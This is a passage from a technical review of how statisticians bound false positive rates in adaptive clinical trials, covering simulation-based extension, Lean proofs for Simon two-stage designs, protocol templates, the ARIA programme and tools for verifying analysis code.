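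The example with two unknowns comes from Sklar's thesis. The trial uses Thompson sampling to divide its patients between two treatments, and declares a treatment effective if the posterior probability that its response rate exceeds 60% is at least 95%. Sklar covered response rates from 38% to 82% with 16,384 grid points and simulated about 838,000 trials at each. (The thesis gives the upper end as 88%, but its log odds of 1.5 correspond to 82%.) The final bound was less than one percentage point above the plain simulation estimate everywhere in this range. Its highest value was about 7%, compared with about 9% in an earlier attempt that used 1,024 points and 25,000 simulated trials at each.

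Yang and colleagues based the trial with four patient groups on a published cancer trial design. Its Bayesian analysis assumes that the groups are probably similar, so good results in one group raise the estimates for the others. The error rate is low when the treatment works in none of the groups, which is the case the original designers had calibrated for. It is very high when the treatment works extremely well in one group and not at all in the other three. The simulations took four hours on a single graphics processor. A computer could instead have calculated the exact error rate at each grid point, because four groups of 35 patients have only about 1.7 million possible combinations of results.

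An FDA official suggested the third trial as a test case. It starts with three treatments and a control, with analyses after 200, 300 and 400 patients. At each analysis, the trial may drop weak treatments, stop for futility or take the best treatment into a second stage. The second stage assigns up to 400 more patients to that treatment or the control, and has one interim and one final analysis. Every decision uses the same kind of Bayesian model.

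Yang and colleagues calibrated this design for all response rates between 27% and 73%. They used small tiles and up to 524,288 runs where the error rate was high, and large tiles with as few as 2,048 runs where it was low. This took 38.6 million tiles and five days on one graphics processor. They calculate that a uniform grid at the finest spacing would have needed 281 trillion tiles. (Anyone copying their grid should know that the smallest tiles probably extended 0.000488 either side of the centre in log odds, not 0.00488 as printed. The larger tiles would have lost about half a percentage point to the bound, far more than they report.)

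The calibrated trial succeeds at the final analysis if the posterior probability of a benefit is above 93.7%. At the worst point, simulation error adds about 0.16 percentage points to the bound on the error rate and extending the bound across the tile adds about 0.06, so the true error rate there is probably around 2.3%. The simulations included the futility stops, so the guarantee depends on the committee obeying them.

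At that worst point, the control and two of the treatments have response rates of 62%, while the third treatment has 27%. Yang and colleagues think that the bad treatment makes the arms look less alike, so the model pulls the other arms' chance results less strongly towards the average. A sponsor that simulated only the case where all four arms are equal would have missed this point and found a lower error rate.

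### Outside the region

In this example, 27% is the lowest response rate in the region, so the worst point lies at the region's edge. When Yang and colleagues let the third treatment's response rate fall further, the error rate rose above 2.5% and levelled off at about 3.1%. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover those values. If the worst tile touches the edge of the region, the sponsor should extend the region and calibrate again, unless it can explain why values beyond the edge are impossible.

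Clinical knowledge may justify a boundary by ruling out extreme values, as in FDA's cancer example. The sponsor can also use the trial's own data to calculate a range that contains the nuisance parameter with, say, 99.9% probability, control the error within that range, and add 0.1 percentage points for the chance that the range misses the parameter. As a third option, Sklar suggests building a fallback into the protocol. For example, the trial could drop any arm whose response rate looks too extreme at the first analysis, and a simpler argument could then cover what remains.

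### The number of unknowns

The number of tiles grows very quickly with the number of unknown parameters. Suppose each arm has 100 patients, normal outcomes and its own unknown mean, and the sponsor wants to cover a range of one standard deviation for each mean. If the simulated rate is 2% everywhere and the limit is 2.5%, the bound implies these numbers:

| Unknown means | Tiles needed |
|---|---|
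| 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 7,700 |
| 3 | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 240 million |
| 6 | 12 trillion |

Using larger tiles where the error rate is low makes the computation more manageable, and Sklar says the examples with three or four unknowns can run on a home computer. Six unknowns would probably require too much computation for most designs unless someone finds a shortcut. One possible shortcut is to remove an unknown. If outcomes are normally distributed and every decision depends only on differences between arms, the control average can be fixed at any value without affecting the error rate.

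Slow analyses are also a problem. The third demonstration averaged more than two million simulated trials per second, partly because it used tables calculated in advance. If a Bayesian analysis took ten seconds per trial, even the example with two unknowns would be infeasible.

### The model still has to be right

CSE covers the parameter values between those simulated, within one model of the patients, but it doesn't show that the model is true. If outcomes drift over time and the model leaves this out, the guarantee is no better than that of an ordinary simulation. A steady drift could be added as another unknown parameter, because CSE also covers logistic regression, which can include enrolment date as a predictor. Other settings that are held fixed, such as enrolment speed or dropout rate, need their own scenarios, and the guarantee doesn't cover values between the ones simulated.

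For survival trials, the method works with the exponential distribution and some others, but real survival times may follow none of them. The sponsor can then simulate from the normal approximation that holds in large trials, but the result is again approximate. Yang and colleagues have demonstrated CSE only for normal and binomial outcomes.

The method tolerates approximations in the trial's own analysis. If the code calculates a posterior probability slightly wrongly, the simulations include the mistake, and the error rate they give is still correct for a trial that uses the same code. That error rate would not be correct if the statisticians switched to a more accurate program for the final analysis.

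### Changing a trial that has already started

CSE may also help with unplanned changes, because it offers a way to apply the conditional error principle when a trial has nuisance parameters. Sklar proposes comparing the old and new plans' error rates, conditional on the data so far, at every value in the region. The change is allowed if the new plan's upper bound is nowhere above the old plan's lower bound. In principle, this would let a trial add a treatment that nobody had thought of at the start. However, every comparison adds simulation error, and Yang and colleagues leave the details of repeated changes to future work.

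### Software and regulators

The code for CSE is available for free in a package called imprint. Sklar's company, Confirm Solutions, developed it with a grant from ACX Grants, and Sklar describes it as a prototype. According to Yang and colleagues, it needs much more work before general use, including support for other kinds of outcome and a way to estimate in advance how much computation a run will need.

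New designs still come with more conventional evidence. *Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (2026) proposes a design for cancer trials with survival endpoints. The paper simulates the familywise error rate under a global null and checks numerically that the design's stopping boundaries hold across the weights and interim timings that arose in the simulations.

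CSE could save regulators some work. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 report on FDA's programme for complex designs, in which reviewers asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of five case studies. They also quote a 2018 account of the European position that a sponsor needs a special reason to rely on simulation if a design with an analytical proof is available. CSE makes the distinction between simulation and proof less clear, because its result is a theorem about the simulated design, subject to a stated risk of simulation error.

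A sponsor working from ICH's draft could use CSE to establish whether the grid is fine enough and whether there are enough runs, both of which a simulation report has to address. The sponsor would still have to justify the model and the range of parameter values. Sklar has suggested that regulators agree in advance on a list of acceptable models, such as binomial outcomes and certain survival distributions, so that software could check the error rate of any design that uses them without further negotiation. Binomial outcomes would be a sensible place to start, because if each patient either responds or doesn't, and patients are independent with the same response rate within each arm, the shape of the distribution isn't open to dispute.

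## Writing the protocol as a formal specification and proving its error bound

With CSE, a reader still has to trust a theorem on paper, the simulation code and a stated risk of bad luck in the simulations. For some designs, a proof assistant can check the whole argument instead, from the trial's rules to the limit on its false positive rate. A guarantee of this kind has four parts:

- Formal specification: the trial's rules, written as a function that takes the patients' outcomes and returns success or failure.
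- Probability model: how the outcomes arise, for example that patients respond independently with the same probability.
- Theorem: a statement that, under this model, the probability of success is within the limit everywhere in the null region.
- Proof: a chain of logical steps from the definitions to the theorem.

The proof assistant checks only the proof, so people have to judge whether the specification, the model and the theorem describe the trial they are going to run.

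### What the M11 template makes machine-readable

The formal specification has to start from the protocol, which is usually a long prose document. On 19 November 2025, ICH adopted M11, a common electronic template for protocols. The US edition is FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026). The European edition came into effect on 11 June 2026, according to EMA's *ICH M11 Clinical electronic structured harmonised protocol (CeSHarP)* (2025). This 302-page technical specification defines every field so that computers can exchange protocols.

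Some fields accept only values from a coded list, while others accept any text. The table shows where the template would put the details of a small cancer trial that treats 10 patients, stops if at most 1 responds, and otherwise treats 19 more.

| Detail | Form in M11 |
|---|---|
| The design is adaptive | Choice from a list |
| The trial has one arm | Choice from a list |
| It enrols at most 29 patients | A number, marked as a target or a maximum |
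| It stops if at most 1 of the first 10 responds | Free text |
| It succeeds if more than 5 of the 29 respond | Free text |
| The false positive rate must not exceed 5% | Free text |
| The committee may override the stopping rule | Free text, or a document outside the protocol |

A computer could use these fields to find every adaptive trial in a database, but not to calculate a trial's error rate. The template also has two headings for the stopping rules, and the writer must keep the two entries consistent.

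ICH didn't design M11 to do more than this. FDA notes in the accompanying guidance that the template doesn't explain how to design a good trial or what a good protocol looks like. The template allows extra appendices, so a sponsor could attach a formal specification, or submit it separately if it has to stay confidential.

Writing the specification forces the sponsor to settle questions that prose can leave open. In the cancer trial, "the first 10" could mean the first 10 patients to enrol or the first 10 with a result. The sponsor also has to decide whether a patient who drops out before the assessment counts as a non-responder, and what to do if an eleventh patient enrols while doctors are still assessing the tenth.

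*StatClaim* found a gap of this kind when it translated part of a real analysis plan into its own language. The 2018 plan was for AERISTO, a trial with 500 patients per arm that tested inhalers for chronic lung disease. It set a margin of −0.1 for a symptom score, but neither the plan nor the protocol stated whether a higher score was better. If higher scores meant worse symptoms, the direction of the null hypothesis would have to be reversed.

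### An exact proof for a trial with 29 patients

The cancer trial is one of the two-stage designs that Richard Simon published in 1989. The drug is of no interest if its true response rate is 10% or lower, and a false positive means continuing its development anyway. Let X₁ be the number of responders among the first 10 patients and X₂ the number among the next 19. The specification fits on one line:

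success if X₁ ≥ 2 and X₁ + X₂ ≥ 6

If the trial stops early, X₂ is the number who would have responded, and the rule ignores it. The model is that each patient responds independently with probability p. The probability of success is then

R(p) = Σ C(10, x) pˣ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ˣ × P(at least 6 − x of 19 respond), over x from 2 to 10

C(10, x) is the number of ways to choose x of the 10 patients. Multiplied out, R(p) is a polynomial in p. At a response rate of 10%, it comes to about 4.7%:

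| Responders among the first 10 | Probability | Responders needed among the next 19 | Probability | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 73.6% | Trial stops | – | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 4 | 11.5% | 2.23% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 3 | 29.5% | 1.69% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 2 | 58.0% | 0.65% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 1 | 86.5% | 0.13% |
| 6 or more | 0.01% | 0 | 100% | 0.01% |

Lean can check without rounding that R is at most 5%. When p is 1/10, the probability of any particular set of results for 29 patients is a whole number divided by 10²⁹, so Lean only has to compare two whole numbers, about 4.71 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷.

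The null region also includes every response rate below 10%. The proof gives each patient a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the patient as a responder if the number is below the response rate p. Lowering p can turn responders into non-responders but never the reverse. Losing a responder can't turn a failed trial into a successful one, because both parts of the rule set a minimum number of responders. So R can't rise as p falls, and the calculation at 10% covers the whole region.

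The argument still holds if patients have different response rates, as long as each rate is at most 10% and the patients respond independently. It would fail if the rule set an upper limit on responders, for example by stopping the trial whenever more than eight of the first 10 patients responded.

*StatClaim* has produced Lean proofs of this kind for all 102 designs in Simon's tables, including this one. Each proof covers every response rate up to the null value, and a second proof for each design establishes its power at the planned response rate. The proofs don't show that Simon's designs have the smallest possible samples, which the software checks only by numerical search. Recalculating the 1989 tables also revealed four early-stopping probabilities that were off by more than half a percentage point, though none affected the error bounds.

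### Giving the committee freedom

The theorem so far assumes that the committee stops the trial whenever at most 1 of the first 10 patients responds. To let the committee depart from this rule, the specification has to include its decision as an unknown. Suppose the committee may stop or continue after any result, but may not declare success early. The theorem then reads:

for every decision rule d and every response rate p up to 10%, the probability of success is at most 5%

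There are 2,048 such rules if the decision depends only on the number of responders, because the committee can stop or continue at each of the 11 possible values. The new theorem is false for Simon's design, because a committee that always continues gives a useless drug a 6.4% chance of success.

The sponsor can fix this by requiring 7 responders instead of 6. Whatever the committee does, success then requires at least 7 responders among the 29 patients, which has a probability of 2.2% at a response rate of 10%. This proof doesn't depend on the committee's reasons, so it also covers a decision based on safety data or news from another trial. However, the change lowers power from 80.5% to 73.9% if the true response rate is 30% and the committee follows the original rule.

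If the committee may also change the size of the second stage, the theorem must hold for every rule for choosing that size from the first-stage data. The combination test's guarantee has this form. For a trial that may stop at any time, the matching theorem is Ville's inequality, the general form of the limit on the gambler's winnings in anytime-valid tests. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that it holds for any stopping rule.

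Word order matters in these statements. "There is a threshold that works for every committee" is a useful guarantee, but "for every committee there is a threshold that works" is nearly worthless, because the right threshold could depend on what the committee is going to do. The two are easy to confuse in English, but they are different theorems in Lean.

### Adding a control arm

In a trial with a control arm, the control group's response rate is a nuisance parameter, so the proof has to bound the error rate for every response rate the two arms could share, from 0 to 100%, not just at the edge of that range.

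Suppose a trial has 10 patients in each arm and succeeds if the drug has at least five more responders than the control. The error rate is highest in the middle of the range:

| Response rate in both arms | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 1.29% |
| 40% | 1.86% |
| 50% | 2.07% |

Above 50%, the same figures return in reverse order. All of them are below 2.5%, but they are only points on a grid. To cover the values in between, group the possible results by the total number of responders, k. If both arms have the same response rate, every way of distributing k responders among the 20 patients is equally likely, whatever that rate is. Let c(k) be the share of these arrangements that lead to success. Then

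R(p) = Σ c(k) × P(exactly k of 20 respond), over k from 0 to 20

The probabilities add up to one, so R(p) is a weighted average of the shares and can't exceed the largest of them. The shares don't depend on p, so a computer can count them exactly. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two response rates, keeps every share within the limit by design. *StatClaim*'s Lean proof for Fisher's test uses this argument and covers every response rate the two groups could have in common, including 0 and 100%.

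In the example, the largest share is 3.49%, when 9 or 11 patients respond, so this bound isn't good enough for a limit of 2.5%. It improves if we add a twenty-first patient whose outcome the rule ignores. The real error rate stays the same, but the new shares are averages of neighbouring old ones:

c′(k) = (k/21) × c(k − 1) + (1 − k/21) × c(k)

The largest of the 22 fractions is now 2.42%, so checking them proves that the error rate is below 2.5% at every common response rate. Adding more ignored patients would bring the bound closer to the true maximum of 2.07%.

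The same method works for an adaptive trial with a maximum size, except that the computer counts the arrangements that lead to success under the adaptation rule. The proof also has to cover harmful drugs, which is easy here because a lower response rate on the drug can only make success less likely. Covering them may be harder if the allocation depends on earlier results. With several drugs, some of which work, the patients no longer share one response rate, so the polynomial has several unknowns.

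Trial size is also a practical limit. A trial with 20 patients has about a million possible sets of results, and one with 200 has about 10⁶⁰, so the software must count them in large groups. *StatClaim* states that exact counting limits the size of trial some of its methods can handle. Larger designs can use CSE, but the guarantee then depends on simulation again.

### What a reader still has to trust

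According to *End-to-End Formalization of Quantum Error Correction* (2026), once Lean accepts a proof, a reader has to check only that the formal statement means what its author intended and that Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step, is correct. The kernel is less of a concern because it is small, many people use it and outsiders have audited it.

A mistake in the theorem's statement is a bigger risk. Suppose the protocol counts 5 responders as a success, but the specification requires more than 5. Lean will correctly accept a proof that the specified trial has an error rate of 4.7%, even though the trial in the protocol has an error rate of 10.2%. Lean will also accept a proof of any error bound if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, but no real trial can meet those assumptions.

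*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) cites three separate projects that found such mistakes, in which formal statements differed from the claims they were supposed to express. Coretto also formalised five classical results in statistics and listed the 32 mathematical conditions they needed. His sources stated 22 and took nine for granted. The last came from a common argument that applies the law of large numbers at a parameter value that depends on the data, although the ordinary law applies only to a value fixed beforehand. The conclusion was still right, but the argument needed a stronger theorem.

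Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the command "sorry", or assume a result as an axiom. A reviewer can use Lean to list everything a theorem depends on, and *StatClaim* does not issue a certificate if the list contains anything other than three standard axioms. A reader still has to trust *StatClaim*'s translation of the trial into Lean, because nobody has formally verified that part of the software.

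### What researchers have formalised so far

No confirmatory trial appears to have used a machine-checked proof of its error rate. *StatClaim* used Lean to check part of AERISTO's plan, years after the plan was written. It checked only how the main family of tests fits together with the secondary ones, and assumed without proof that each part works as the literature claims, including that the individual tests control their error rates.

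The Simon designs count as formalised sequential tests, but they are small, single-arm, early-phase designs. For trials with repeated looks, *StatClaim* can so far only divide the permitted error between the looks, and it assumes that each look's test stays within its share. With two looks at 1.25% each, the critical value is 2.24. Pocock's method lowers this to 2.18 by accounting for the overlap between the looks.

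To prove Pocock's boundary for normal outcomes, someone would have to formalise the joint distribution of the test statistics and rigorously bound the integral that gives the error rate. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contains the normal distribution, and the Interval library for Rocq, another proof assistant, can prove upper and lower bounds on an integral. But a proof in Rocq doesn't automatically count as one in Lean, so someone would have to combine the two systems or do all the work in one.

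Coretto reports that Mathlib had no central limit theorem in February 2026 but had one by October. Isabelle, a third proof assistant, had one years earlier. The theorem explains why a test statistic approximately follows the bell curve in large samples, but it doesn't bound the difference in a trial of a given size. With 100 observations, the usual general bound on that difference is more than four percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the error rate itself should be 2.5%. Exact counting is much better for small trials with binary outcomes.

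*Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) constructs the random path that statisticians use to approximate the accumulating evidence in a large trial. This construction could help with alpha spending, where the looks can come at any time. For anytime-valid tests, Mathlib has Doob's maximal inequality, which gives the gambler's bound for any trial with a maximum size. The last step, from these general theorems to the rules of a particular trial, seems to be missing.

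The new statistical libraries don't yet work well together. Coretto describes Statlib, which covers e-values (the gambler's winnings, in effect) among other topics, and StatLean, which covers limit theorems but assumes 44 results as axioms rather than proving them. These and related projects use six different versions of the Lean tools, and only one of the projects builds on another. A sponsor would need to check which of a library's results have been proved before relying on it.

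Probabilistic model checking is an alternative to a proof assistant. The user describes the trial as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and the program calculates the chance of reaching success. Simon's trial needs fewer than 500 states, one for each possible combination of patient and responder counts. Some model checkers, such as PRISM, can return the answer as a formula in p. Model checking takes much less work than a proof in Lean, but the reader has to trust a large program instead of Lean's small kernel.

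### The ARIA project on trial design

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) once planned to test this kind of guarantee on clinical trials. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024, originally aimed to have AI systems propose decisions in safety-critical fields and to accept only those with a mathematical guarantee. The call for applications listed clinical trials as an example, alongside energy and telecommunications networks, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

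On 3 April 2025, Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced that ARIA would fund its project with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford. The two groups planned a system to recommend good practice to trial designers and provide "verifiable safety guarantees". Lindus Health expected it to reduce costs, errors and trial setup time. The announcement didn't specify what the system would guarantee. It could be, for example, a bound on the false positive rate or a check that the protocol contains no contradictions.

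In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI systems. It later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, which could have taken projects like this one further. The first-round projects were to run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. ARIA now concentrates on general tools for proof and on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. Its programme page features a first-round project on pharmaceutical supply chains but describes no results from the trial-design project.

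*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme (May 2026), gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and international agreement to use powerful AI only behind mathematical safeguards had become less likely. Ammann moved the £18 million for specialised AI systems to the general tools. Clinical trial optimisation is still listed as a possible application, but the programme ends in 2027, so trial designers may have to adapt the tools themselves.

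### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the effort alone would have ruled out machine-checked proofs for most trials. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI tools to change this. Coretto says that with AI, a researcher already loses minutes instead of days to a failed proof attempt, and can try several approaches at once.

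According to *EconCSLib* (2026), by early 2026 the best AI models could translate a research paper's definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean, but not reliably without extra checks. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes AI agents that needed bounds on how far a count of successes can be from its average. Mathlib didn't have them, so the agents proved them and added them to a shared library, which a later project used. Trials with binary outcomes rely on the same kind of count, so the first few proofs will probably take much more work than later ones, which can reuse their results.

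AI is well suited to writing proofs in Lean because the proof assistant rejects wrong ones, so any number of failed attempts does no harm. A wrong specification is more dangerous because Lean cannot detect it. As Ammann puts it, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people should spend their time reading those.

*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) offers a way to organise that reading. It compares every assumption in a formal theorem with the source text and records the evidence for it. A sponsor could do the same by linking each line of the specification to a sentence in the protocol and asking a statistician who wrote neither to check the pairs. This might take an hour for Simon's trial and could take weeks for a platform trial, but reviewers have to understand the rules anyway.

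### The model of the patients

The main objection to such a proof is that it can't show that real patients behave as the model assumes. Simon's trial compares its patients with a fixed response rate of 10%, taken from past experience. If the hospitals in the trial happen to treat healthier patients, 15% of whom would respond without the drug, a useless drug succeeds 20% of the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this trial because its assumption about the response rate is false.

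The objection is correct, but it applies equally to simulation and to proofs on paper, which use the same models. A formal proof at least makes every assumption visible, and assumptions can be removed one at a time to see whether the proof still works. In Simon's trial, the proof depended on patients' responses being independent but not on all patients having the same response rate. A simulation would have to try many patterns of response rates and would still leave others out.

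A certificate may make people less careful about the model. A reviewer with limited time may see the word "verified" and ask fewer questions about the patients. To help prevent this, *StatClaim* prints the assumptions next to every result and labels separately what is proved in Lean, what comes from the literature and what the user has merely declared, though this helps only if reviewers read the labels.

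For randomised trials, a better answer is to choose a test that needs fewer assumptions about patients, such as the randomisation test that corrects for drift. If the drug affects nobody's outcome, the test's error bound follows from the random allocation, which the sponsor controls, rather than from a model of how patients respond. The bound therefore holds even if patients in the same hospital resemble one another. A machine-checked proof for such a test would answer much of the objection, though the test would still lose power when allocation is strongly adaptive.

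## Checking the code that analyses the trial

A proof covers a trial's rules, but not the programs that randomise patients, prepare the data and run the tests. If one of these programs contains a mistake, the real trial follows different rules from the ones in the proof. In a fixed trial, statisticians can correct the program and repeat the analysis, but in an adaptive trial the mistake may already have led the committee to drop the better dose, which reanalysis can't undo.

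### A trial with its arms swapped

In 2018, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a three-month support programme had helped to keep people with chronic lung disease out of hospital in a trial of 240 patients. In October 2019, the journal *JAMA* retracted the paper and published a corrected version because the analysis had swapped the two arms. Patients in the programme actually had more hospitalisations and emergency visits for their disease over six months, an average of 1.40 each, compared with 0.72 under usual care, according to AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019).

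The mistake was in a file that prepared the data for analysis. The randomisation data coded the arms as 1 and 2, and a step that should have recoded them as 0 and 1 reversed them. *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) explains that the analyst had run some test programs, but their output showed only a variable called "arm", with no label for which arm was which. The p-value did not reveal the mistake either, because swapping the arms in a two-sided test reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the p-value, here 0.004, unchanged.

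Simulating a useless drug wouldn't reveal a mistake such as swapping the two arms, because a one-sided test still has a false positive rate of 2.5% when both arms have the same outcomes. But in a trial with 90% power, the swap would let a harmful drug pass the test 90% of the time if its harm were as large as the benefit the trial was designed to detect. A better check is to invent a dataset in which the drug clearly works and run it through every program, from the randomisation list to the final table.

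Johns Hopkins has since introduced a procedure for verifying each trial analysis at the beginning and end. In 2024, another *JAMA* journal retracted a trial of vaping as a way to stop smoking, two months after publication, because the researchers had reported "significant coding errors" and other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper claiming vaping tops nicotine gum for smoking cessation retracted from JAMA* (2024).

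### What regulators require and what sponsors do

Regulators leave most of the choices to the sponsor, and none of the documents described here prescribes a particular way of checking code. FDA said in 2015 that it doesn't require any particular statistical software, but it wants the submission to document which packages and versions the sponsor used. Under ICH's 1998 guideline on statistical principles, E9, sponsors should use reliable software and document how they tested it. ICH's 2025 guideline on good clinical practice adds documented quality control of statistical programming, including the analyses that go to the data monitoring committee.

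Sponsors usually start by validating the software, which means showing that a package gives the right answers on their own computers. They can test it on reference datasets with known answers, such as those from the US standards institute NIST. For their own code, they write suites of small tests that run again whenever the code changes. For the most important results, they often use independent double programming. A second programmer writes the analysis from the statistical plan without seeing the first program, and the team investigates any difference in the results.

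Programs that use random numbers are harder to test because they have no single correct output. In the NIST report *Formal Methods for Statistical Software*, Black (2019) suggests testing the random number generator separately, then testing the rest of the program with a fixed list of numbers. For an adaptive trial, a tester could choose numbers that put interim results just above and just below each boundary. Black considers rerunning a program with the same seed a weak test, because it shows only that the software hasn't got worse.

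Double programming works best when the two programs have little in common. Black gives an example with hundreds of thousands of numbers between 0 and 1, plus one enormous number at the start and its negative at the end. The correct total is about 53,195, but a simple sum gives 38,581 in R, which looks plausible, and 0 in Python. Both results are wrong because adding a small number to a huge one loses digits of the small number. Two programmers who both used R's simple sum would agree on the wrong answer, but they would notice a discrepancy if one of them had used Python.

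The programmers may also work from the same data. In the lung disease trial, a second programmer who began with the prepared dataset would have reproduced the swapped arms. The second programmer could have found the mistake only by going back to the original randomisation list.

### How StatWhy checks a program

A program can also run exactly as its author intended but use a test in the wrong situation or report the wrong p-value. *StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2025) describes a free tool that looks for such mistakes in programs written in the language OCaml. It works in five steps:

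1. The programmer adds comments in a formal language. They state what must be true before the analysis, for example that the data come from a normal distribution, and what the analysis will conclude.
2. StatWhy translates the program into the language of Why3, a general platform for verifying software.
3. Why3 looks up the contract for each statistical test in the program. The contract lists the conditions that the test needs and the conclusion it supports. Why3 then generates logical statements to prove, such as "the programmer's declared conditions include everything this test needs".
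4. Solvers, which are programs that search for proofs automatically, try to prove each statement.
5. If a statement remains unproved, the programmer can look at it to see which condition is missing or which conclusion is wrong.

For example, the contract for Student's t-test requires two independent samples from normal distributions with equal variances. If the programmer doesn't state that the variances are equal, the verification fails. The programmer can then add the assumption or use Welch's test, which doesn't need it. StatWhy doesn't check whether the variances are equal, so its main benefit here is that the programmer has to think about the assumption and write it down.

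### The logic behind it

Hoare logic, a standard way to reason about programs, uses statements of the form "if this is true before the program runs, that is true afterwards". For instance, if x is 3 and the program adds 1 to x, then x is 4 afterwards. Hypothesis tests don't fit this form easily, because a significant result doesn't guarantee that the drug works.

Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, solve this problem by defining a statistical belief. Suppose a test gives a p-value of 0.03. To believe that the drug works, in their sense, is to know that at least one of these is true:

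- The drug works.
- The data are unlucky, to a degree that has a probability of 3% if the drug doesn't work.
- The data don't meet the test's conditions.

This statement is true even when the drug is useless, so the logic can prove it.

The logic also keeps a history of every test the program has run, and running the same test twice adds two entries. The p-value for a belief has to account for the relevant tests in the history, so a program can't run five tests and report the best one as if it were the only one.

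Finally, the logic requires the analyst to believe, before a two-sided test, that an effect in either direction is possible and, before a one-sided test, to know that an effect in the opposite direction is impossible. The one-sided requirement is unsuitable for drug trials, because few sponsors could honestly declare that a new drug can't be worse than the control. It is also stricter than necessary, because an ordinary one-sided test remains valid if the drug is harmful.

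### A missing correction

One example in the StatWhy paper is a program that tests the same hypothesis on two datasets and reports the smaller p-value. When the drug has no effect and the datasets are independent, the program reports a p-value below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases.

The programmer declares that nobody has run earlier tests, that both datasets come from the same normal distribution, and that its mean could be higher or lower than the value in the null hypothesis. These declarations satisfy the contract for both t-tests. The history then contains two tests of the same hypothesis, so StatWhy applies the Bonferroni correction, which adds the p-values. To accept the program, the solvers would have to prove that the smaller of two p-values always equals their sum. This is false, so the verification fails. It succeeds if the programmer reports the sum instead, which is 0.43 here.

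StatWhy needs no patient data for this check because the proof covers every possible pair of p-values. A sponsor could therefore run the check while planning the trial.

The same rule applies when a program compares a new drug with two existing ones and reports that the new drug beats at least one of them. StatWhy has a different rule for the claim that the new drug beats both. It accepts the smaller p-value, which is unsafe for clinical trials. Suppose the new drug is much better than drug A but no better than drug B, and the p-values are 0.001 and 0.40. StatWhy would accept a program that reports 0.001 for the claim that the new drug beats both.

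The rule comes from a calculation that assumes the new drug beats neither rival. In that case, the chance that both results would look at least as good as those observed can't exceed the smaller p-value. But even then, the smaller p-value falls below 0.05 more than 5% of the time. Strong control also has to cover the case where the drug beats just one rival. The larger p-value, 0.40, is valid in both cases. A program that used the smaller one could pass verification and still produce a false claim almost every time the new drug is far better than one rival but no better than the other. *User Documentation for StatWhy v1.4.0* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga) presents a similar program, with three comparisons, as a correct example. A sponsor would have to change this rule before using the tool.

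### Evaluation and the Python version

The StatWhy paper reports 48 verification times on a laptop, ranging from 0.37 to 16.39 seconds. Eighteen of these, all about 9 seconds, are for programs that combine 2 to 10 hypotheses. The other 30 are for five standard methods of comparing groups, each with two to seven groups. The manual reports 11 more verification times for single tests, ranging from 0.43 to 8.75 seconds.

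*Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, 2026) extends the approach to Python. Programmers write the conditions as comments in the Python code. A separate program, mypy, works out the type of each variable, because Why3 must distinguish whole numbers from real ones. Functions from outside libraries such as SciPy get contracts, which the tool assumes they satisfy.

Their main example combines p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from three studies of whether a medicine causes harm. The program runs without error and gives a combined p-value of about 0.12, but verification fails because the programmer hasn't declared that the p-values are free of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often.

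Programs that combined p-values from 2 to 30 studies took at most 8 seconds to verify. Comparisons of several groups took longer, as these times for seven groups show. The Python tests ran on a different laptop, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the language.

| Method | Comparisons | OCaml | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnett's test | 6 | 9.8 s | 35.4 s |
| Tukey's test | 21 | 16.4 s | 87.9 s |
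| Steel-Dwass test | 21 | 16.2 s | 93.7 s |

Even a minute and a half is short compared with the time it takes to write the analysis. The evaluations don't measure how many mistakes the tools would find in real trial code, which matters more. Trial statisticians also mostly use SAS and R, which neither tool can read.

### What the tools don't establish

StatWhy and Why3-py assume that whatever the programmer declares about the patients is true, for example that their outcomes are normal and independent. They would therefore have accepted the analysis with the swapped arms. The programmer would have declared that one dataset came from the support programme and the other from usual care, and the tools cannot check which patients are in each dataset.

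The tools also assume that the numerical library is correct. According to an earlier version of the paper, Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga's *StatWhy* (2024), the test functions are often hard to verify because they rely on rules of thumb, such as a minimum sample size, that may have no mathematical proof. The history covers only the tests in the program, so an analyst who tries ten analyses elsewhere and puts the best one into a new program can still declare that the history is empty.

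Neither tool shows that an adaptive design controls its error rate. The manual's list of supported tests has no group sequential test, and the existing rule for repeated tests, which adds their p-values, would be a poor substitute. Suppose a trial has a one-sided p-value of 0.16 at halfway and 0.005 at the end. The trial easily succeeds with Pocock's boundary, but the rule gives 0.165, which is too high to count as success.

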